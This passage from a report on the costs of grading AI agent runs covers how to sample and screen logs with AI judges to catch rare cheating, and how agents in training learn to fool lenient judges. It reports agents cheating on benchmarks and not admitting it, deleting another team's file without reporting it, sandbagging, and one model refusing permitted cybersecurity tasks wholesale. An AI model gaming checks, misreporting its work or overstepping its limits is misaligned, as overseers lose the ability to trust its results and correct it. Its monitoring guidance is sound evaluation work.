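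People should also decide in advance how many runs to grade. Ameur and colleagues simulated teams that recalculated an ordinary 95% margin after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The margin contained the true pass rate every time in only 53.5% of the simulations. A team that stops as soon as the result looks decisive could easily stop when the margin excludes the true rate. Margins that allow for repeated checking contained the true rate every time in 99.5% of the simulations, but they were wider, so a team that uses them needs more grades to reach the same precision.

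## Which runs should people read to find rare failures?

To find rare cheating or harmful actions, people should read the runs that an AI judge or a simple search flags as suspicious, plus a smaller random sample of the rest. If one run in a hundred contains cheating, about 99 of every 100 runs picked purely at random will contain none. A purely random sample works well for estimating a pass rate, because every run adds information whether it passed or failed.

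If the agent cheats in 0.8% of its runs, there is a 46% chance that the 96 random runs from the earlier pass-rate example contain no cheating. A sample of suspicious runs will contain far more cases, but it can't show how common cheating is.

### How many random runs it takes to see one case

Suppose a share *p* of all runs is bad. The chance that one random run is good is 1 − p, so the chance that *n* independent runs are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run, this must be 5% or less:

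(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln (1 − p)

When bad runs are rare, the answer is close to 3 ÷ p.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives some realistic values of *p*. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

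The table shows the formula's results for five of the models. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's news report on the tracker, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The reading time is based on an assumed half an hour per run.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Random runs needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
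| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 | 187 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 | 36 hours |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 | 18 hours |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 15 | 7.5 hours |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 | 2 hours |

Random reading is therefore fine for finding cheating by an agent that cheats often, but very slow for one that rarely does. The 187 hours of reading would find only about three cases on average, probably too few to show all the ways the agent cheats. If the 373 runs contain no cheating, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.8%.

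A team shouldn't simply copy a rate from the table, because its own agents may cheat more or less often than these models did in Gray Swan's scenarios.

### Screening 10,000 runs

Suppose a team has 10,000 runs, of which 1% are bad. An AI judge reads all of them, catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
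| Good runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

People read only the 585 flagged runs. At half an hour each, this takes about 293 hours instead of 5,000 for all the runs, but it misses 10 bad runs. Finding each bad run takes about 3 hours of reading, compared with 50 hours in a random sample.

Only 15% of the flagged runs are bad, even though the judge is fairly accurate, because there are so many more good runs to flag by mistake. The number of runs that people have to read is:

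flagged runs = total runs × [p × share of bad runs caught + (1 − p) × share of good runs wrongly flagged]

When *p* is small, nearly all the runs people read are false alarms. If only 0.1% of the runs were bad, people would still read about 509 runs and find 9 bad ones.

Reducing false alarms therefore saves a lot of money. At $60 an hour, reading the 585 runs costs $17,550, while a judge that costs 10 cents per run adds only $1,000. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of good runs instead of 5% would leave people 189 runs to read and save almost $12,000, so it would be worth using even if it cost several times as much.

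The assumed accuracy is realistic but optimistic. In October 2025, METR released MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts for testing AI judges. The transcripts cover 21 models and 403 tasks, mostly in software and research. METR tested how well judges could detect cheating and *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. The best judges caught 80% to 90% of bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of good ones. If the judge in the example caught 80%, people would read 575 runs and miss 20 bad ones.

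Contractors and METR staff read 2,690 of the transcripts and found bad behaviour in 1,676. But METR had told the agents to misbehave in 1,505 of the runs, which leaves about 171 natural cases. METR warns that the prompted cases are often obvious, so a judge may catch a smaller share of natural ones. METR does not report the reading time, but at half an hour per transcript, the reading would have taken about 1,345 hours.

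METR's judges were much better at detecting sandbagging when they could see the agent's private reasoning, but seeing it made little difference in detecting cheating, which usually shows up in the code. A team looking only for cheating might save tokens by leaving the reasoning out, though it should first test whether its own judge does as well without it.

### Clues that need no AI judge

Some bad runs stand out before anyone reads them. METR found natural examples of cheating partly by looking for unusual scores and searching for words such as "exploit" and "hack". A model also pre-sorted some transcripts, and people read every suspected case before it went into the dataset as cheating. METR ended up with 103 natural examples.

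The UK AI Security Institute learned a lot from simple counts. It had 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Staff first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and noticed that some models were refusing the tasks. They then counted the messages in every transcript. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in those transcripts were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that".

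That model had not really attempted almost a third of its tasks, so its pass rate was poor evidence of what it could do. The problem was also common enough that a random sample of ten transcripts from that model would have had a 97% chance of including at least one of these refusals. The counting was useful because it showed how many runs were affected, at almost no cost.

The institute also used GPT-4.1 to look for particular statements, such as a claim that the task was impossible. It checked only 90 transcripts, ten from each model, at a cost of about £30 per statement, or £300 in total. Checking all 6,390 would have cost about £2,100 per statement. The method was expensive because GPT-4.1 checked each of the agent's messages separately. The institute had first tried giving it whole transcripts, but the results were less reliable. The institute gives no figure for staff time.

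Keyword searches are cheaper but miss cases. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK institute, METR and other organisations, describes a search for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search found a few but missed clear refusals worded differently in other transcripts.

Agents' own reports are unreliable here too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes a UK study in which all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it when asked.

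### What AI judges have found in evaluation logs

Kapoor and colleagues used an AI judge to inspect 2,184 of the 21,730 runs behind their leaderboard, from four of its nine benchmarks. The judge was GPT-5, used through Docent, a tool that asks a language model written questions about each transcript. The questions covered six topics, including shortcuts, violations of instructions and technical obstacles. On one benchmark, the team found eight cases in which an agent had come across a task's answer online. Across three benchmarks, agents had hit an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

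Kapoor and colleagues also found a serious bug during the inspection. One of the agents they tested on airline customer service came from the benchmark's official code, and its instructions included a few worked examples, some of which were taken from the test itself. They discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and they had to throw out the results.

The same examples went into the instructions every time, so this bug was not a rare failure. Someone could have saved the $1,000 by reading a single run carefully before the others started and comparing the examples with the test. Reading a few runs early takes little effort and can catch this kind of mistake.

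Kapoor and colleagues don't report what the inspection cost. Their logs average about 115,000 tokens per run, and GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens, so asking one question about all 2,184 runs would have cost roughly $300.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old evaluation logs for cheating, but there were too many for people to read them all. Instead, three AI judges read each transcript and rated their confidence that the agent had cheated from 1 to 10 (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). CAISI counted an average of 5 or more as a detection. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

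The judges found few successful cases on most benchmarks:

- On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, GPT-5 solved a puzzle with an answer or walkthrough from the internet three times, and o3 did so once.
- On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up a newer version of the software twice, and o4-mini passed the tests on five tasks without properly fixing the problem.
- On CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit a particular security flaw, five models found ways to get the required result without using that flaw.

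Reading runs at random would have been a poor way to find the cases on SWE-bench Verified. A reader would have needed to read 387 of o3's 498 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of its two lookups. Failed attempts at cheating were much more common, and CAISI found them across many models and benchmarks.

On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same weaknesses in the same tasks. Cheating that clusters in a few tasks is easier to find than cheating spread evenly at the same average rate. For example, an average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that an agent cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others. Someone who suspected that scenario would need to read only 14 of its runs, instead of 373 from the whole set. The first readings should therefore cover as many different tasks as possible.

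CAISI does not report its costs or staff time. Using three judges instead of one triples the token cost, but at 10 cents per judge for each run, the two extra judges would add only $2,000 in the example with 10,000 runs, about the cost of reading 67 false alarms.

### Why people should also read unflagged runs

People checked flagged runs in both investigations, but neither investigation measured how many bad runs the judge had missed. Kapoor and colleagues checked 116 flags on three benchmarks and found that 87% to 100% were correct, depending on the benchmark. They didn't check for misses because that is much harder in long transcripts. Without a flag, a reader doesn't know what to look for, and a problem could be anywhere in the run. CAISI also warns that its tool may have missed some cases.

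MALT gives an idea of how many problems searches can miss. METR presumes that 8,229 of its transcripts are good because its searches turned up nothing, but nobody reviewed them. Based on the transcripts people did read, METR estimates that 6% of the unreviewed ones are mislabeled. That would be about 490 runs, almost three times the number of natural cases it had found. Many could be minor, since METR's labels also cover things like giving up early.

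A later audit found far more cheating on Cybench than CAISI had. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes the audit, in which researchers individually reviewed 1,518 runs across 22 models and 23 tasks. When models weren't told not to cheat, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. Kouremetis puts CAISI's earlier figure at 0.3% of Cybench logs. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of successful runs and the other a share of all logs, and the models were different. Still, the gap is large enough that a low number of detections should not reassure a team much.

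To check for misses, people can read a random sample of the unflagged runs. In the worked example, 10 of the 9,415 unflagged runs are bad. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, people would need to read about 2,440 runs, which would take about 1,220 hours. Random sampling is therefore a bad way to find the remaining cases, but it is useful for ruling out a large number of misses. The table shows what a team could conclude, with 95% confidence, if every unflagged run it read was good.

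| Unflagged runs read | Reading time | Most bad runs missed | Smallest share of bad runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 hours | 276 | 25% |
| 300 | 150 hours | 92 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 500 hours | 27 | 77% |

At $60 an hour, the audit of 300 runs costs $9,000, and it shows only that the judge caught at least about half of the bad runs. It still seems worth doing, because without it, nobody would know if the judge had missed several hundred bad runs.

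If the audit finds a bad run, the team should work out what the judge missed and search all the runs for that problem. One bad run would also raise the estimate from 90 bad runs in 10,000 to about 121, because each of the 300 audited runs represents about 31 unflagged ones.

Testing the judge on known bad runs is a cheaper way to measure how many it catches. If it flags 45 of 50 such runs, its true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is one source of these runs. Its tasks have built-in opportunities to cheat, and a program can reliably detect when an agent takes one. A team can also use the public part of MALT, which has 7,179 runs. But a judge that recognises known kinds of cheating may miss new ones, so this test can't fully replace the audit.

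### An order of work

For the 10,000 runs in the example, a team could proceed as follows:

1. **Read a few runs from every group.** Three runs from each of 20 combinations of model and task type would take 30 hours. Dubois and colleagues suggest including successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that hit a token limit, and cases where an agent solved a hard task but failed easier ones. It is best to do this before paying for the full set of runs.

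2. **Write the question for the judge.** It should say what counts as a bad run and give examples of what does and doesn't. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, does not limit cheating to breaking an explicit rule, so a question about broken rules alone would be too narrow. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends also giving the judge the intended solution, which made its own judges much more reliable.

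3. **Test the judge on labelled runs.** Labelling 100 runs would take 50 hours. About half should be bad, which a random sample won't provide, since 400 random runs would contain only about four bad ones. Dubois and colleagues report an F1 of 0.998 for a judge that looked for refusals, but cheating is usually harder to recognise.

4. **Screen all the runs.** This costs about $1,000. CAISI found it useful to begin with an overzealous judge, for example one that flags any use of the internet, and then to narrow the question as people reviewed the results. If the team is worried only about inflated pass rates, it can skip the failed runs. A search for harmful actions should include them.

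5. **Read the flagged runs.** This takes 293 hours at half an hour each, but may go faster if the judge gives the numbers of the suspicious messages, as CAISI's did. The team should save its decisions so that it can use them to test later judges.

6. **Audit the rest.** Reading 300 random unflagged runs takes another 150 hours.

The total is about 523 hours of reading, which costs around $32,000 including the judge, compared with $300,000 for reading every run. A team with less money could reduce the 293 hours by reading the flagged runs with the highest confidence first and stopping when it no longer finds bad ones. It would then have to include the unread flagged runs in the audit, because some of them will be bad.

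## How does the price of grading limit evaluation and training?

In most published agent evaluations, running the agents costs more than grading them, largely because evaluators pick tasks that a program can grade. If people had to read every run, grading would often cost more than running the agents. Training needs far more grades than evaluation, sometimes hundreds of thousands for one agent. At that volume, human graders are too expensive, and often so are the most accurate AI judges, so developers tend to train agents on work that is cheap to check.

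### Running the agents and grading them

Kapoor and colleagues spent their $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The money paid for computing for the 21,730 runs. Grading probably added little to the cost, since most of these benchmarks come with test programs or answer keys.

An AI judge at 10 cents per run would have added about $2,200. Human reviewers paid $50 an hour would have added about $850,000, or 21 times the cost of the runs, if they took 47 minutes per run, the average for Sun and colleagues. A university could afford a leaderboard of this size only because programs could check most of the answers.

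Published totals often combine the cost of running the agent with the cost of grading its work. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an analysis presenting the EvalEval Coalition's work, puts one evaluation on PaperBench's 20 papers at about $9,500. About $8,000 of that pays for the agent's model use, and $1,320 (14%) pays for grading with o3-mini. A cheaper judge would therefore save little, unless the evaluators had been using one as expensive as o1.

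### Shorter benchmarks and repeated runs

Evaluators can save on both runs and grading by using fewer tasks. This works very well for static benchmarks, in which a model answers fixed questions. Hugging Face reports that HELM, a large collection of such tests, ranked models nearly the same with 1/100 to 1/200 of the computing. Other researchers cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%.

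At best, agent benchmarks can be made only 2 to 3.5 times smaller without changing how the agents rank. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) does this by keeping only the tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails give little information about which agent is better.

The saving is small partly because agent benchmarks are already short. CORE-Bench has 45 tasks and SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50, so a hundredfold cut would leave less than one task. An agent's result on a task also varies from run to run, and a shorter benchmark averages out less of that variation.

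The filter preserves the ranking of agents but not their scores. An agent that passes 80% of the full benchmark might pass only half of the mid-difficulty tasks. The filter also requires earlier results for every task, and mid-difficulty tasks can become easy as agents improve. The paper therefore recommends running the full benchmark at the start, to check for drift, and after major jumps in capability. At the current rate of progress, that could easily be several times a year.

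Repeating runs raises the cost instead. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Using 3.5 times fewer tasks would reduce that to $91,000, still more than twice the original total. Kapoor and colleagues ran each combination of model and agent software once. Wang and colleagues also ran each model only once on OSWorld-Pro, following an older benchmark on which a run can cost thousands of dollars per model. To save money, they also used each judge only once.

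A single run per task is often enough to estimate an agent's average pass rate. With about 300 tasks, the margin of error around a 50% pass rate is less than 6 points. But customers may also care whether an agent succeeds every time. Hugging Face cites a result on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where the pass rate fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the agent would pass all eight runs on fewer than 2% of tasks. The agent must therefore solve some tasks reliably and others only occasionally, and evaluators need repeated runs to find out which.

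### Correcting grades by hand

Another way to save money is to accept the automatic grades without checking them. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8% on CORE-Bench with automatic grading and 95.5% after manual scoring. The benchmark has 45 tasks, so eight of the ten apparent failures were really successes.

The agent's runs cost only $87. Having a person spend half an hour checking each of the ten failures, at $60 an hour, would cost $300. That seems well worth it, because the check led the researchers to declare the benchmark solved. Without it, developers might have spent far more trying to fix an agent that already worked.

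The website gives a manual score for only the first of the top three agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in second place with 62.2%, may have lost points to the same grading errors, so comparing its score with 95.5% would be unfair. But once people find the errors, they can correct the answer key and regrade every agent's saved answers at almost no cost.

### Can only large laboratories afford good evaluations?

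Hugging Face warns that high costs could concentrate evaluation among the companies that build the models. For example, testing six models on PaperBench with three attempts each would cost more than $150,000.

Falling prices weaken this argument. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 68% for $1,351, according to Princeton University. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the following month, got the same score with the same agent software for $506. On CORE-Bench, the cost fell from $412 with Opus 4.1 to $87 with Opus 4.5, while the score rose from 51.1% to 77.8%. Different agent software explains part of that improvement.

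But evaluators are also setting longer tasks. Wang and colleagues allowed agents up to 250 steps, compared with 100 in the original OSWorld. An agent usually resends its history at every step, so a run with 2.5 times as many steps can use about six times as many input tokens.

Shared logs can also reduce costs. Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens. Reading them once with GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about $5,000, so another team could check the grades or look for a new kind of failure at an eighth of the original cost. However, the logs can't show how a new model would perform.

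Using an expensive evaluation twice halves its cost per use, while the mid-difficulty filter cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Hugging Face argues that using each evaluation twice would save more than all the methods of shortening benchmarks combined, which seems too optimistic for agent benchmarks.

Universities can afford rigorous evaluation on benchmarks with automatic grading, though they may need help, so the claim that only large laboratories can afford it is too strong for those benchmarks. OpenAI and Google gave the Princeton team free use of their models for the leaderboard, and so paid part of the cost of an independent test of their own products. The claim is closer to the truth for repeated attempts at PaperBench, and for work that only experts can grade, where cheaper tokens don't lower the experts' fees.

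### Half a million grades for one agent

Agents learn partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent attempts tasks, each attempt receives a grade called a reward, and training adjusts the model to make well-graded behaviour more likely. Trainers often collect several attempts at each task and compare them before updating the model.

A large training run might have 1,000 updates, with 64 tasks per update and eight attempts per task:

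1,000 × 64 × 8 = 512,000 runs

Many published experiments are smaller. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) uses the same batch size and number of attempts but only 300 updates, or about 154,000 runs. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate a computer using 75 updates, each with eight attempts at each of eight tasks, or 4,800 runs per agent.

The table shows what 512,000 grades would cost. The row for grading every step assumes 50 steps per run and uses the step length and token prices from the earlier comparison of judging methods.

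| Grader | Cost per run | Cost of 512,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Shepherd 9B | $0.0013 | about $700 |
| AI judge at 10 cents per run | $0.10 | $51,200 |
| AI judge called for each step, with caching | $1.69 | $865,000 |
| People, 47 minutes per run at $50 an hour | $39.17 | $20 million |
| PaperBench's o3-mini judge | $66 | $34 million |

Grading every step takes 25.6 million calls. Human grading takes about 401,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 200 people. Human grading is also far too slow, since each update needs 512 grades, or about 400 hours of reading. In one experiment in *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a complete update with a batch of 128 took about six minutes.

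Grading can cost more than the rest of training, even at 10 cents per run. Wan and colleagues trained each agent for about a day on eight graphics processors (GPUs). At $1.05 per GPU-hour, that is about $200 per agent, or 4 cents per run. A judge at 10 cents per run would cost more than twice as much as the GPU time. For an agent based on a large model, with runs that cost $2 each, the same judge would add only 5% to the cost.

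### Training on what is easy to check

The usual solution is to train on tasks with automatic tests, though these can still add computing costs. In *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), checking a mathematical answer against the key took little computation, but running programs accounted for most of the work of grading code and tool use. These programs ran on CPUs while the GPUs continued with other attempts.

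The tests also need upkeep. Wan and colleagues point out that a program needs special code to read each application's files or settings, and that this code can stop working when the application changes. An answer key can also go out of date, for example when a task asks for a company's chief executive and the company appoints a new one. For a task such as drawing a picture, nobody can list all the acceptable results in advance.

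The tests are also sometimes wrong. Wan and colleagues compared automatic checks with an AI judge on about 1,000 runs, and the two disagreed on 71. A person then reviewed those 71 runs without knowing which verdict came from which method, and agreed with the AI judge on 48. If the reviewer was right, the automatic checks were wrong on at least about 5% of all the runs.

The cost of grading also affects which tasks agents are trained on. *RubricEM* (2026), which trains agents to write long research reports, notes that most openly published work instead uses questions with short or otherwise checkable answers. Training on these questions teaches an agent to find facts. It may also improve the agent's ability to weigh conflicting sources or organise a long argument, but it doesn't directly reward either.

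### One grade per run, or one per step

Most trainers reduce the number of grades by giving each run one grade at the end, so a useful step and a pointless one in the same run get the same credit. Grading each step separately could help, but the results so far are mixed.

When Wan and colleagues gave every step its own reward, the average success rate on test tasks fell by 3.4 points for one base model and barely changed for another. Adding the average step score to the grade for the whole run worked better. In presentation software, this raised test success from 33.6% to 38.8%. Repeated runs typically differed by about two points, so the gain is encouraging but not conclusive. Liu and colleagues got a clear improvement from scoring every action, but their tasks were short and text-based, and the scoring cost at most $30 per training run.

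As a compromise, *RubricEM* divides each run into four stages (planning, research, review and answer) and has a judge score each stage. For 512,000 runs, this would require about 2 million scores, compared with 25.6 million if the judge scored each of 50 steps per run. This seems sensible for research reports, because people can judge a plan more easily than an individual search.

### Small judges in place of automatic tests

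A small trained judge, such as OS-Shepherd, is another way to make these grades affordable. Wan and colleagues built one called SeekJudge, which has 9 billion parameters. It turns each step into a few lines of text, then looks closely at individual screenshots when it needs a detail. Training took about 41 hours on eight GPUs, but a team can reuse the judge for many agents.

The researchers then compared SeekJudge with the automatic checks as a source of training rewards, using two base models on three parts of OSWorld. The automatic checks also determined the final test scores, which should have favoured the agents trained on them. Agents trained with SeekJudge still scored 3.3 points higher on average. The agents trained with automatic checks did better on the training tasks, so they may have overfitted to them.

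This is good evidence that a cheap judge can be accurate enough for training, but each part had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks. SeekJudge still depended partly on automatic grading, because Wan and colleagues used about 1,000 automatically graded runs to adjust its scores. In the one setting where they tried it without this adjustment, it still did 6.1 points better than the automatic checks.

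### Judging 3,000 failed runs for $3

Trainers can also use a judge to prepare training examples before training begins. The number of grades then depends on how many runs they have collected, not on how many updates they make.

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, used this approach to recover useful examples from failed runs. An agent that fails at one task may have done a different task correctly. For instance, it might compare seven suppliers and find that even the best is slightly over the price limit. That run fails as a purchase but could be a good example of comparing suppliers. The method works as follows:

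1. A model classifies the failure and discards runs that contain nothing useful.
2. The model lists what the agent actually achieved.
3. It writes a new instruction that the run would satisfy, and gives its confidence.
4. A different model checks whether the run really satisfies the new instruction.

The team keeps a run if both models are confident enough. For 3,000 failed runs on WebArena, the whole process cost $2.98, took 26 minutes, and produced 2,144 training examples. A small Qwen model trained on these examples passed 26.5% of new tasks, compared with 17.8% when trained only on successful runs.

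This was cheap mainly because the records were short. Each call read only 1,800 to 3,000 tokens of text, whereas one run in OSWorld-Pro has about 145,000 tokens, including screenshots. Ding also used GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, with discounts for delayed processing and cached text. The checking model was open and ran on rented GPUs.

At the same price per token, grading all 3,000 runs would cost at most about $170 if they were as long as those in OSWorld-Pro. That is still cheap, but a model this inexpensive might not judge them well. GPT-4o mini did little better than guessing as a judge on PaperBench.

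Human checking cost much more than the AI judging. Three doctoral students each spent about three hours rating 200 of the relabelled WebArena runs. At $15 an hour, those nine hours would cost $135, or 45 times as much as processing all 3,000 runs. Of the examples that both models accepted, the students judged 97.1% to be valid.

However, one of the paper's examples looks doubtful. The original task was to list a software project's open issues that nobody had updated for 30 days. The new instruction asks for all open issues, with their labels and dates. The agent had opened a page with 11 issues, but its final answer mentioned only eight. Both models accepted the run, apparently because the information had appeared on the screen. An agent trained on this example could learn to leave out part of an answer.

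### How much of the computing goes on grading

Few reports on training give the share of computing used for grading, and those that do measure it in different ways. Wan and colleagues found that each exchange between the agent and the computer took 58.5 seconds, of which 18.3 (31%) were overhead, mostly waiting for the judge. They reduced the overhead to 7.9 seconds out of 48.8 (16%) by having the judge process earlier steps while the computer carried out later ones.

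*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a judge for every round of an agent's web search. Training took 11.7 hours instead of 8.8, which the paper reports as a 33% increase. It also used five GPUs instead of four, because the judge needed its own, so total compute rose 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5 GPU-hours.

A judge can also take up GPUs that it hardly uses. Gao and colleagues reserved 4 of 32 GPUs for a small judge and found that it used only 7.4% of their capacity on average. Grading work arrives in bursts when runs finish, and the GPUs sit idle in between.

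Gao and colleagues solved this by sending the runs to shared servers that start up only when there is something to grade. In a test with 16 GPUs, this freed four GPUs for the agents and cut the time to produce a batch of runs from 158 to 77 seconds. The total cost didn't necessarily halve, because the shared servers cost money too. But several teams can share them, and their busy periods will rarely coincide exactly.

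Grading can be a much smaller share of the cost than a paper reports. Ding estimates that judging made up 42% of the combined cost of judging and training, based on a training cost of $4.20. But the paper also reports that training took 4.4 hours on eight GPUs at $1.05 per GPU-hour, which comes to about $37. At that cost, judging would be about 7% of the total.

### What a wrong grade costs

In evaluation, a wrong grade makes a score less accurate, but the evaluators can correct the grade later. If they have kept the logs, they can do this without rerunning the agent, as with CORE-Bench.

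Wrong grades do more harm in training than in evaluation because the agent learns from each grade before anyone has corrected it. Sun and colleagues write that about 90% accuracy is a common target for a judge used in training. At that accuracy, a training run with 512,000 grades would have about 51,200 wrong ones.

The harm depends on the other attempts at the same task. A common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) converts each grade into an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt:

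advantage = (grade − average grade of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's grades

Suppose an agent fails a difficult task in all eight attempts. With correct grades, every attempt gets 0, and the agent learns nothing from the group because the grades don't differ. If the judge wrongly gives one attempt a 1, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. That attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6, and the others get −0.4 each. In a group with four real successes and four failures, each success gets only +1, so the false success is reinforced more than twice as strongly as each of these real ones.

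This could happen often. Gemini 3 Flash accepted about 20% of the failed runs in *OSReward*. If its errors were independent, it would accept at least one of eight failed runs 83% of the time. But a judge often makes the same mistake on similar attempts, and if it wrongly accepts all eight, the grades are again equal and do no harm.

An overly strict judge is a smaller problem, since it mostly fails to reward good attempts, but the agent may then learn too little. Wan and colleagues found little sign that agents learned to fool a strict judge called OS-Themis. Agents trained with it still did worse on new tasks than those trained with SeekJudge.

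Rewards from a more lenient judge, CUAJudge, were misleading. During training, the share of runs it passed rose by 30.1 points, but the share that passed the automatic checks rose by only 5.1. The agents had mostly learned to produce runs the judge would accept. Errors in the automatic checks could explain some of the 25-point gap, but probably not all of it.

At the start of training, CUAJudge was stricter than the automatic checks, with a pass rate 7.4 points lower. By the end, its pass rate was 17.7 points higher. A team that tested it only before training would have missed this problem, because the agents had not yet learned to exploit its weaknesses.

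Trainers should therefore keep checking the judge while the agent is learning. In the example with 1,000 updates, people could grade 50 random runs after every 100 updates. At 47 minutes per run and $50 an hour, grading these 500 runs would cost about $20,000. That is about 40% of the $51,200 cost of the AI judge, but only 2% of the roughly $1 million cost of producing the runs at $2 each. If the human and AI pass rates start to diverge, the team can stop before it spends the rest of the budget training the agent to fool the judge.
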